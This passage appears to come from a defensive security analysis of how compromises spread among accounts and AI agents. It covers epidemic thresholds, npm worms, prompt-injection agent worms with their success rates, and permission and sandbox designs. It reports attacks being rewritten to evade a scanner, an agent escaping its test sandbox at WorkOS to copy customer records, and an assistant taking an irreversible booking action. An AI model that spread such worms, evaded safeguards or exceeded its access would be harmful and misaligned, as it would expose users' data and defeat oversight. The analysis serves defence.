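The rate at which chains of messages multiply is a better measure than the average. In a chain, one account writes to a second, the second writes to a third, and so on. Once chains in this network are long, each extra step multiplies their number by about 36.4, which is much more than 20 because so many chains pass through hubs.

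In symbols, let A be a table with a row and a column for each account, containing a 1 wherever one account writes to another and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplier is the largest eigenvalue of A, written λ₁. If p is the chance that a message causes a takeover, the attack can keep growing only if:

p × λ₁ > 1

R is 0.03 × 36.4, or about 1.09. The attack can grow once p passes 2.7%, below the 5% threshold calculated from the average of 20 contacts. If nobody could take over the hubs, R would be 0.27.

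Cleaning up hijacked accounts raises the threshold. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) explains that Kephart and White modelled computer viruses as an epidemic and found that infection persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. In 2003, Yang Wang and colleagues related this threshold to the eigenvalue. If β is the chance per round that a hijacked account takes over a given contact, and δ is the chance per round that someone cleans a hijacked account, the infection dies out when β/δ is below 1/λ₁. Their model allows an attacker to retake a cleaned account.

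### The Google Docs worm

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails that seemed to share a Google document. The link opened Google's real consent screen, where a fake app named "Google Docs" asked for permission to manage the user's email and contacts. If the user approved, the app sent the same email to their contacts. It was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, although each copy needed a person's approval.

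Google said that it stopped the attack within about an hour and that the attack affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had over a billion users, so this could mean up to about a million people. Google did not publish the number of seeds, so the amplification factor cannot be calculated. Google could act quickly because it had issued all the app's tokens and could revoke them itself.

### Worms in shared code

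Programmers publish reusable code in packages, which others download from public registries. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through it.

NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes how the worm spread. It searched an infected computer for credentials, such as GitHub tokens and keys for cloud services, and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. It then used the stolen credentials to log in to npm as the developer and add malicious code to other packages. Anyone who installed one of those packages could be infected too.

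The security company Socket disclosed the attack on 15 September. It began with a package called @ctrl/tinycolor, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). On 23 September, that report counted over 180 affected packages, while CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) counted over 500. If the first package was the only seed, CISA's count gives about 500 packages per seed. Two weeks after the disclosure, CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) also counted over 500 and said the number was still growing.

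These counts can't be converted into a reproduction number. One developer may control dozens of packages, so 500 packages could mean far fewer than 500 stolen accounts. An investigator would also need to know which thefts led to which others.

A second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared on 24 November 2025, according to Fortinet. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), citing an analysis by the monitoring company Datadog, reports that it compromised 796 packages with a total of more than 20 million weekly downloads. The worm needed no central server to spread. It was programmed to destroy files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, although the analysis doesn't show how often this happened. The download figure measures how popular the packages normally are. It doesn't show how many computers the worm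 infected, because one computer can download a package many times and some downloads would have been of clean versions.

Similar attacks continued in 2026. On 11 May, researchers found "Mini Shai-Hulud" in over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, the main Python package registry (LiteLLM, 2026). In August, a worm called ChainDrop hit over 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day as Muncaster's article, gives a count from the security company Aikido that is more than three times as high. The two counts may have used different cut-off times or counting rules, so ChainDrop's factor is uncertain by at least that much.

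Some of the later cases were small when researchers found them. In September 2026, Aikido detected a known Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases after a 111-day gap (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). In October, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported the worm in one release of the Tensorlake package. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks have become ordinary. The run of cases supports this, although published cases probably overstate the typical size here too.

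### Why the October 2026 LiteLLM attack was not a worm

LiteLLM makes software that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the software through the company's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally made public on 27 May. Staff noticed the mistake and removed the file that contained the key, but never revoked the key.

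On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter a platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and someone had given them one belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker took it, used it to steal two engineers' tokens, and eventually used those to start and approve the malicious release. The attacker did not need to hijack an agent, because the access the agents had been given was enough.

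The release stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that an outside researcher raised the alarm 26 minutes after the upload. By then the attacker had been inside LiteLLM's systems for 11 days. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials. When Martin wrote, five days after the release, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

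Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes code that stole credentials and checked every hour for more code to run. None of these reports describes the code publishing copies of itself, so the attack doesn't appear to qualify as self-spreading. It was closer to the Drift break-in, where one initial compromise reached many victims in a single step. The attacker could still have used the stolen credentials to spread it by hand, or sent self-copying code through the hourly check.

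An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, comes closer to qualifying. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* lists a Kubernetes worm among the attack's components. Kubernetes is software that manages programs across groups of machines.

### Early experiments with agents

Three studies from 2024 showed that instructions could spread from one AI system to another. In one, the Morris II worm targeted email assistants that look up old messages when writing replies. If an assistant retrieved the attacker's email, it leaked data and forwarded the instructions to the next assistant. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Morris II used simplified assistants, and that the attack ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the email.

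In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari studied agents that send messages directly to one another. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), one compromised agent could infect others through their normal communication, and the spread resembled an epidemic.

*Agent Smith*, by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, simulated up to a million agents that all ran on the same image-reading model and chatted in random pairs each round. The researchers put one specially altered image into one agent's memory, and it reached almost all the agents in about 30 rounds. They calculated that the infection dies out if an agent's chance of recovering in each round is at least half its chance of infecting a partner.

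### A worm on a real agent platform

Zhang and colleagues tested a worm on an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents that can use files, run commands and send messages. In April 2026, people were running more than 40,000 copies of OpenClaw. The researchers kept their test agents on an isolated network, where the agents could communicate only through a simulated chat channel.

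The worm could spread through a web link, a malicious skill from a public marketplace, or a plain message. A trial counted as a success only if the target agent saved the worm in its own settings, ran the attacker's task after a restart, and passed the worm on during an ordinary conversation. Of the 2,250 trials, run on five models, 63% succeeded. Skills worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for plain messages and 51% for web links.

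An infected agent could try up to three times to infect its target. The last column below multiplies the success rate by five, because the researchers assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per round:

| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts | New takeovers per round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
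| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

The researchers call this figure the reproduction number, but it covers only one round. An agent that stays infected for several rounds can cause more takeovers. The figure for Kimi also understates spread, because the 40% excludes agents that passed the worm on without running the attacker's task. The worm spread in 55% of Kimi trials, which gives 2.75 new takeovers per round.

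The researchers also started 90 chains of infection and followed each for up to five steps. Chains that used skills lasted 4.8 steps on average, and those that used web links lasted 4.1. Those that used plain messages lasted only 3.0, because each model reworded the instructions and made them vaguer.

They then used a formula to project how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents, without running it at that scale. If people cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, the share infected at any one time would settle at 95–97%. If people cleaned half, it would still be 37–58%. With only one contact per round and half of the infected agents cleaned, the worm would die out.

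### What stopped the worm

Running the agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the worm in every trial. A sandbox is a closed environment whose changes disappear at the end of a session, so the agent could no longer save the worm in its permanent settings and had nothing left to pass on.

Blocking the commands used in the attacker's task was much less effective. The task never ran, but the worm still spread in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the block. A company that looked only for harmful commands would have missed these infected agents. Written warnings in the agent's settings lowered the overall success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Their effect was limited because the model read them in the same file as the worm's instructions.

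None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. Many were templates, and people who publish their settings may not be typical users, so some agents may still use a sandbox.

### Other recent experiments

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that moves between different agent programs, without any human action, by hiding in files that agents later reread. The study also found that letting an agent read files can be more dangerous than letting it write them, because reading puts the worm's instructions back into the model's input.

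A different kind of worm uses a language model to break into ordinary computers. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released one from a single machine into an isolated virtual network. It looked for a weakness in each target, tried to gain administrator access, and installed a copy of itself. The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor. Attempts often failed, but the worm kept spreading because many copies could keep trying the same targets. A worm can therefore have a high reproduction number even if few of its attempts succeed, provided that failed attempts do the attacker little harm.

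### How far the experiments carry over

Agents in a single experiment often run on the same model, so they tend to fail together. Real networks are more mixed, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 12 of the 15 academic trading systems it examined used models from the GPT-4 family. Mixing models helps only if some of them resist attack. If contacts were spread evenly across the five models in the OpenClaw study, attacks would still succeed 63% of the time on average. If each hijacked agent contacted only five others before someone cleaned it, the worm would die out if fewer than about a third of those contacts were this vulnerable and the rest resisted it.

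Anthropic and OpenAI, which made none of the five models, found success rates between 0.1% and about 4% for a single injection attempt in their own tests. At 1%, an agent that contacted five others would cause 0.05 takeovers on average, and it would have to contact more than 100 for the attack to grow. The comparison is rough because the OpenClaw worm could exchange up to eight turns with its target and start again if it failed.

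The test channel also lacked the ordinary traffic, human readers and content moderation of a real one. Zhang and colleagues expect all three to make a worm spread more slowly and less successfully in practice. They also tested Hermes Agent, a separate program with a security scanner, which blocked the original versions of the attack every time. After they rewrote the attack to get past the scanner, 57% of trials succeeded, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw.

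The contact patterns are the least realistic part. Five contacts per round is an assumption, and so are the random pairs in *Agent Smith*. Real networks have hubs, which help an attack grow, and tight groups, which hold it back. Working out which effect is stronger requires a map of which agents read one another's messages.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a compromise spreading from agent to agent outside a laboratory. The npm worms were ordinary programs that ran on developers' computers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against treating them as evidence that instructions can spread through models in the same way. Small outbreaks among agents could have gone unnoticed, because a hijacked agent writes from a real account to people who expect to hear from it. A large outbreak would be easier to notice,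 because many companies would find their agents sending similar messages.

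## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

The sandbox stopped the OpenClaw worm because it removed an ability the worm needed. Written warnings only made the models less likely to use that ability. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) shows why a company shouldn't rely on a model's restraint. It tested four models with injected instructions to misuse their tools. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that first wrote a plan. More capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complicated instructions.

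The newest models resist far more often in their developers' own tests. But a worst-case calculation assumes that the attack succeeds, so only a change in the agent's access can lower the result. A company has six main options:

1. Remove links that the agent doesn't need.
2. Narrow the scopes of the links that remain.
3. Give reading and acting to separate agents.
4. Put stored credentials where the agent can't read them.
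5. Cap the number of records that each identity can read in a day.
6. Require a person's approval for large or irreversible actions.

The list is ordered roughly from largest to smallest effect on worst-case reach, but the order depends on the map. For the sales agent, hiding the credentials has the largest effect.

### Removing and narrowing access

The sales agent uses the shared drive only to look up prices. The company could move the price list to a separate folder and limit the agent's token to that folder. The agent could then no longer open the 40 files with credentials. This would reduce its worst-case reach from 200,500 people to 50,500 without making the agent less useful.

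If a service doesn't offer such narrow scopes, the company can put a gateway between the agent and the service. The gateway is software that holds the token, checks each call and passes on only the permitted ones. It restrains a hijacked agent, but not a thief who steals the token and calls the service directly. A limit that the service itself enforces works against both, while one written in the agent's prompt doesn't reliably stop either.

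Separating reading from acting makes it harder for an outsider's text to reach a powerful tool. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four other countries, recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the sales company, one agent could read incoming mail and pass on only a customer number, a product and a quantity. Another agent, which never sees the mail, could look up the record and write the reply.

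How well this arrangement works depends on what the reading agent can pass on. If it can write free text, an attacker's instructions can travel in that text and hijack the other agent too. Limiting it to fixed fields leaves much less room for instructions, but the attacker could still make the reading agent enter the wrong customer number.

### Hiding credentials and capping reads

Suppose the company moves the credentials out of the 40 files into a store that the agent can't open. It also sets the customer database to show the agent at most 500 customers' records a day. These changes have very different effects alone and together:

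| Change to the sales agent | Most people exposed on the first day |
|---|---:|
| None | 200,500 |
| Cap of 500 customer records a day | 152,500 |
| No access to the customer database | 152,000 |
| Credentials unreadable | 50,500 |
| Credentials unreadable, and a cap of 500 | 2,500 |
| Credentials unreadable, and no database access | 2,000 |

The 2,500 people are the 2,000 in the mailbox and 500 customers who are not in it. By itself, the cap lowers the total by less than a quarter, because an attacker can still use the credentials to reach 150,000 people. Once the credentials are out of reach, the same cap lowers the remaining total by 95%. Cutting off the database would protect only 500 more people on the first day and would stop the agent from doing its job. The mailbox now accounts for four-fifths of the total, so access to it is the next thing to narrow.

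The database has to enforce the cap, because a thief with the agent's token could bypass a cap in the gateway. It also has to count every customer whose data it returns, including those in search results and exports. Otherwise one search could expose the data of thousands of customers without the agent opening a single record. Edits need a separate cap.

A cap applies to one identity, which is the account or token the database uses to recognise the agent. If the company ran ten agents with separate identities and the same 500-record cap, an attacker who controlled all ten could read 5,000 records a day. A shared identity would limit them to 500 in total, but one busy agent could then use up the allowance and stop the others from working. An attacker can also come back the next day, so a daily cap needs a limit on how long the attacker's access lasts.

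The right cap depends on normal use. An agent that answers 100 emails a day probably needs about 100 records, so a cap of 500 leaves plenty of room. Caps do little when they affect only unusually heavy users, as with the limit of 1,000 friends that Houssiau and colleagues tested. At 23andMe, where the attacker entered 18,222 accounts, a cap of 100 relatives per account would have exposed at most 1.8 million DNA Relatives profiles instead of 5.5 million. However, it would also have prevented customers from seeing most of their distant relatives.

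### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

Requiring approval for outgoing mail is mainly useful for stopping actions that nobody can reverse. It doesn't change which records an agent can read. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. ASD treats the case as an agent pursuing its user's goal in an unintended way, so approval can be useful even without an attacker.

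Software outside the model has to request approval, since a hijacked model can ignore a prompt that tells it to ask. The reviewer's decision must also control whether the action happens. Jarmak warns that if the review is only advisory, the agent can still go ahead after a recorded rejection.

Muruaga proposes scoring each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data are. If the weighted total passes a threshold, the action needs an approval that works once and only for the exact details of that action. An attacker therefore can't get approval for a harmless email and then change the recipient.

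### When permitted actions combine into harm

As with the "lethal trifecta", permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and send email to outsiders can leak the file without breaking any rule.

A combination rule forbids an agent from combining certain types of action in one session. Software outside the model records the types of action the agent has taken and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, once the agent has read a confidential file, it can't send external mail until the session ends.

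Rules that forbid pairs of actions don't block every attack. An agent could read a file, copy its contents into a new document and send that document to a colleague's account that the attacker also controls. If the agent's job requires each pair of these actions, only a rule against the whole sequence can stop the leak. In Muruaga's tests, each area of work needed between three and nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer forbidden sequences. The number of rules depends on how many kinds of harm the company wants to prevent, so adding another email tool doesn't require another rule.

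The sales agent is a hard case because its job is to read customer records and write to people outside the company. Muruaga's system lets a company declare before a session that the task needs a certain pair of actions, and then permits that pair. But this exception also permits the theft the rule was meant to prevent.

The company would need a rule about the details of each action instead. For example, the agent might open only the record that matches the sender's address, and reply only to that address. A stranger who hijacked the agent could then get little through it, unless they forged the sender's address. But the agent would also turn away a genuine customer writing from a new address. Muruaga's system doesn't check such details, although some of the systems tested on the same benchmarks do.

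### Access that only narrows

Muruaga's system, called the Agentic Principal Chain, also covers agents that delegate work to other agents. It describes an agent's scope with four lists: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations it may not perform (X). When an agent delegates a task, the software combines that agent's scope with the scope allowed for the sub-agent's role:

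(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The intersection (∩) contains only what appears on both lists, and the union (∪) contains everything that appears on either. The sub-agent therefore gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it is bound by every prohibition in either scope, so neither agent can remove one.

A budget also limits the number of delegations, total damage score, irreversible actions, data sensitivity, work across different domains and computing cost. Each limit can fall but not rise when an agent delegates. The sub-agent also inherits the damage score accumulated so far.

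Without this inheritance, an attacker could get a fresh budget by delegating. In the earlier example, using the mailbox left the sales agent with 0.2 of its damage budget of 0.5, too little for the drive, which scores 0.3. By default, Muruaga sets a sub-agent's limit at 70% of its parent's, which is 0.35 here. That would be enough for the drive if the sub-agent started with nothing spent, but it inherits the 0.3 spent on the mailbox, so it has only 0.05 left and can't use the drive.

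Under these rules, delegation provably cannot increase reach, because Muruaga defines reach by only the list of resources and the remaining budget. Delegation can't add to the list, and it can't increase the remaining budget because the limit can't rise and the spending carries over. A sub-agent can therefore reach only what the agent that delegated to it could already reach. The same argument applies to each later delegation.

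The proof assumes that the software gives each resource the same score throughout the chain and records spending before each action. It also assumes that the attacker can't compromise that software or forge its signatures. Even then, reach can stay the same at every step, so if a company grants broad access at the start of the chain, agents at the end may still have it. The proof also covers only one chain at a time. Two sub-agents working in parallel could each stay within the remaining budget but together exceed it, unless the software keeps a single running total.

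Muruaga also proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a harm that the combination rules cover. This holds only if the forbidden list includes, for every such harm, at least one pair of actions needed to cause it. The software must also check actions one at a time. Otherwise, one agent could read a file while another sends mail, and each action would be checked without taking the other into account.

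The rules apply only within a single session. This leaves a serious gap in Muruaga's system, because an attacker can have the agent read data in one session and send it out in the next. If the sales agent starts a new session for every email, an instruction injected through one email could make it copy customers' details into a notes field, and a later email could make it send them to the attacker.

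### What Muruaga's tests found

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances across several benchmarks, but the best-known results come from 609 AgentDojo pairs of a user's task and an attack. In these tests, the attacker already controls the agent:

| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the type of work | 0% |
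| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. If the user's task involves creating a calendar event, for example, the software can't detect that a different event came from an attacker. The other four were deletions that succeeded because no rule forbade reading a file and then deleting it.

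The same weakness is clearer on InjecAgent. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because the rules forbid only combinations of actions. Removing a single pair from the forbidden list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%, so a company that overlooks one pair may lose much of the protection.

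Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo pairs to measure how much the restrictions reduced the rate at which it completed the user's task. The rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the software refused all of those actions. With refusals, it fell by 18.8 points in banking but only 4.0 in travel booking.

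These results are strong evidence that correctly written combination rules work. They are weaker evidence that the rules would stop a determined attacker, because most tests inserted the attack at one fixed point and Muruaga designed the 23 more varied attacks. The simulation also did not account for approver fatigue.

### Other permission systems on the same benchmarks

Muruaga compared the system with Progent, a 2025 system that checks each tool call against rules. When the rules were written by hand, none of the tested AgentDojo attacks succeeded against either system. Agents using Progent completed 1.6 percentage points more of their tasks on average, so Muruaga's additional mechanisms brought no measurable advantage in this test. Muruaga's guarantees about delegation may still be useful where one agent passes work to another.

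A simpler approach is to have a model choose the tools a task needs before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results of such a filter from earlier logs of 76 AgentDojo tasks. With the filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as the 67.1% without a defence. With a classifier that looks for injected text, 7.9% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.1% of tasks. Repeating the user's request to the model raised task completion to 82.9% but let 25.4% of attacks succeed.

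The filter works because it chooses tools before the agent reads any outsider's text. It would help the sales agent less, because that agent usually answers emails from strangers and needs both the database and the ability to send mail to do so. The filter would therefore have to leave it with the tools an attacker wants.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces a short list of tools in the operating system kernel. It runs the agent on the seL4 kernel and connects it only to the functions its task requires. In 249 attack cases, the fooled model tried to call other functions 2,095 times, and the kernel blocked every call. But this can't stop an attack that needs only the functions the agent already has.

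Systems that check the details of an action can stop some of those attacks. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on each tool call. Without it, attacks on two models succeeded 44–47% of the time in banking tasks and 59–71% in Slack tasks. With it, no harmful call that the benchmark counted went through in banking or Slack, and only three did in travel booking. In one of those three, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid.

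The benchmark's count also missed some harm. Attackers redirected payments to other payees on the approved list and, in nine cases, got the agent to delete things. A score near zero can therefore leave out attacks that had real effects but did not meet the benchmark's definition of success.

The most direct evidence that detailed checks can interfere with legitimate work comes from *aiAuthZ* (2026), which allowed payments only to known payees. In a small banking test, the two current models it used already resisted every attack, so the check could not lower the attack success rate. But the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the check blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The check did stop seven attacker-directed calls that the models attempted. Whether this protection justifies the lost tasks depends more on how strong future attacks are than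 on the results of this test, because success rates rose sharply when Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Even if a company gives every agent narrow access, two agents may be able to do harm together. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes checking what agents can do by influencing one another, as well as what each can do alone.

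Parisel measures how far apart two actions are in an organisation, because an agent whose authority spans distant departments can do more kinds of damage. The organisation is a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1 and their departments at depth 2. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both actions, the distance is:

2^−(2D + 1) × a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2

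In Parisel's invented company, Finance and Engineering are departments of the same division, so D is 1 and the first part is 1/8. Multiplying that by 1.75, the multiplier for the data involved, gives 0.21875. The company allows each agent a maximum of 0.5.

In the example, one agent requests the release of some data and writes the supporting evidence. Another agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the release. Each agent's widest span is 0.21875, well within the limit, but the pair fails Parisel's joint test because the requesting agent can influence the decision on its own request. In another pair, one agent approves access for an agent that it can also influence. An attacker who took over the approving agent could give the other agent access to the data and steer it into using the data.

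Adding the two scores would not reveal the problem, because the total of 0.4375 is still below 0.5. The joint test checks who can influence whom and who controls whose access. At the sales company, a refunds agent might decide refunds by reading the notes in the customer database. The sales agent can edit those notes, so whoever hijacks the sales agent may be able to obtain refunds, even though that agent has no permission to pay anyone.

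The example shows that such pairs can exist but doesn't show how common they are. Parisel didn't test the method on a real company, so we don't know how many harmless pairs it would flag. The distance ignores the type of action, so reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero from each other. A company would need to combine the method with ordinary limits on what each agent can do.

### The case against tight limits

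The most obvious objection is that restricted agents get less done. If an agent fails at one task in ten because of its limits, employees may do those tasks by hand or secretly connect a less restricted agent, which would leave the company with an agent missing from its inventory, as happened at Vercel. Huang and Zhou (2026) say in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that the central difficulty is finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job.

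The problem with approvals, Huang and Zhou warn, is that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. Suppose the sales agent sends 200 emails a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one, which takes 100 minutes a day. At the attack rates assumed earlier, an attacker would take over the agent about once in ten years. The employee would check roughly half a million harmless emails for each takeover, and would be unlikely to stay alert while doing so.

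The company can reduce the number of requests by blocking the most dangerous actions, allowing the harmless ones automatically and asking a person only about the rest. Muruaga suggests setting the threshold so that the approval burden stays below 15%. For the sales agent, that would mean at most 30 emails a day, or 15 minutes of checking. The software may sort an action into the wrong group, and an attacker will look for harmful actions that seem routine.

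Limits can also make an agent's answers worse without causing a visible failure. A sales agent that can see only the sender's record may quote the full price to a customer whose parent company has negotiated a discount. Huang and Zhou similarly note that filtering an agent's input can leave it without critical information. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent sent a reply would miss some of these errors.

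These objections are strongest against approvals and strict rules about details. They hardly apply to removing access that the agent never uses. The sales agent doesn't need the credentials in the 40 files, and the tool filter in the AgentDojo comparison reduced attacks without a measurable loss of usefulness. Tight containment can also reduce the need for approvals. Huang and Zhou cite OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which can work without asking for approval because a sandbox limits the damage it can do.

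### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. In it, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The sales agent in its original form would clearly go against this advice, because it reads mail from strangers and can open 50,000 customers' records.

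Under the guidance, each agent should have its own identity and keys, and services should refuse any agent that isn't on a register of approved agents. Agents must not change their own permissions. Any access they delegate should expire, and the system should record who granted what to whom. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want approval from a person as well as agreement among several agents. Agreement among agents adds less protection than it seems to if they run on the same model, because one attack may work on all of them.

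The agencies illustrate the danger with an imaginary purchasing agent that can use a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only when it installed the agent. The guidance therefore recommends checking authorisation for every action.

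In September 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, but it is still working on its advice on agents. The guidelines cover how services issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). In a separate article on agents, NIST points out that companies can already use tokens that work only with one named service. If the sales agent's database token were limited in this way, a thief who stole it couldn't use it on the mailbox. But NIST adds that broad permissions tied to job roles remain common, even in companies that have adopted modern systems.

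NIST's work on agents began in February 2026 with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can grant an agent the minimum access when it can't predict what the agent will need to do, and how to treat data that become more sensitive when an agent combines them. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November. Companies that want a detailed standard for agents' permissions will probably have to wait, but they can apply the advice on tokens now.

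### Safeguards that people have to switch on

The joint guidance also recommends safe defaults, such as an agent that stops and asks a person when it is uncertain. Past cases support this advice. Hardly any 23andMe customers used the app for the optional second login step, and most people in the survey by Symeonidis and colleagues had never used the privacy setting they said they wanted. All the published OpenClaw configurations left the sandbox off, and Vercel's "sensitive" option was off by default.

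People may leave a safeguard off because they don't know about it, find it inconvenient or assume the vendor has chosen a safe setting, and we can't tell from these cases which reason applied. But the cases do show that a reviewer shouldn't lower a worst-case estimate merely because a product offers a safeguard. The reviewer needs to check that the safeguard is on for the agent under review and that the agent can't turn it off.

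A strict default can fail too, if it interrupts people so often that they disable it. Vendors can avoid most of this by making the least disruptive limits the default. A new agent could start with only the tools its task needs, a generous cap on reading and no access to stored credentials. An administrator could then grant more access if needed, and the change would appear in the agent's inventory.

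## Limiting how fast and how long a compromise can run

A cap of 500 customer records a day doesn't stop an attacker from returning the next day. The total loss also depends on how long the access lasts:

records exposed ≤ permitted rate × time to containment

Suppose the company has hidden the 40 files' credentials and set the cap. The company takes five days to notice that someone has hijacked the sales agent, then ends the access immediately. The attacker can have read at most 5 days × 500 records a day = 2,500 customer records. The mailbox has no cap, so messages from all 2,000 correspondents could have leaked on the first day, bringing the total to at most 4,500 people.

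The cap should count records read in the previous 24 hours. If it resets at midnight instead, a compromise that lasts five days from noon spans six dates, so the attacker can use the full daily cap six times and read 3,000 records.

Without a cap, an attacker copying 14 records a second could take all 50,000 customer records within an hour, so noticing after one day instead of five would not protect anyone. With the cap of 500 records a day, copying the whole database would take 100 days, and noticing four days sooner would protect 2,000 people.

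The same arithmetic applies to spread. In the earlier example, the hijacked agent wrote to 20 people before someone stopped it, and R was 0.6. Suppose the company lets the agent send 20 unsolicited messages a day. If the company stops the agent within a day, R stays at 0.6. If the company takes two days, the agent can write to 40 people, so R rises to 1.2 and the attack can keep growing.

### The WorkOS incident

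WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. In October 2026 an AI agent copied records from one of WorkOS's internal tools, which did not limit how fast anyone could read them.

The agent belonged to a security researcher who was running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX, which uses AI agents for break-in tests. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent escaped from its isolated test environment, much as OpenAI's models had in July, and found the tool's interface on the public internet. The interface accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own computers.

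WorkOS's sales team used the tool to look up customers. It combined data from the company's customer database, support system and communication systems. The agent first got in on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems that day, but only after the bulk retrieval had ended. WorkOS took the tool off the public internet the same day and had replaced or revoked the connected services' credentials by 31 October.

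The agent obtained names, contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), said someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework, but the company did not yet know who. The researcher then came forward, and a forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs. The assurance that the data were deleted and never shared is based on the researcher's word.

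WorkOS named four causes: the tool's exposure to the internet, the weak credential, the missing rate limit and monitoring that detected the compromise too late. The company had already moved most of its internal tools, but not this one, to a newer platform with stronger controls.

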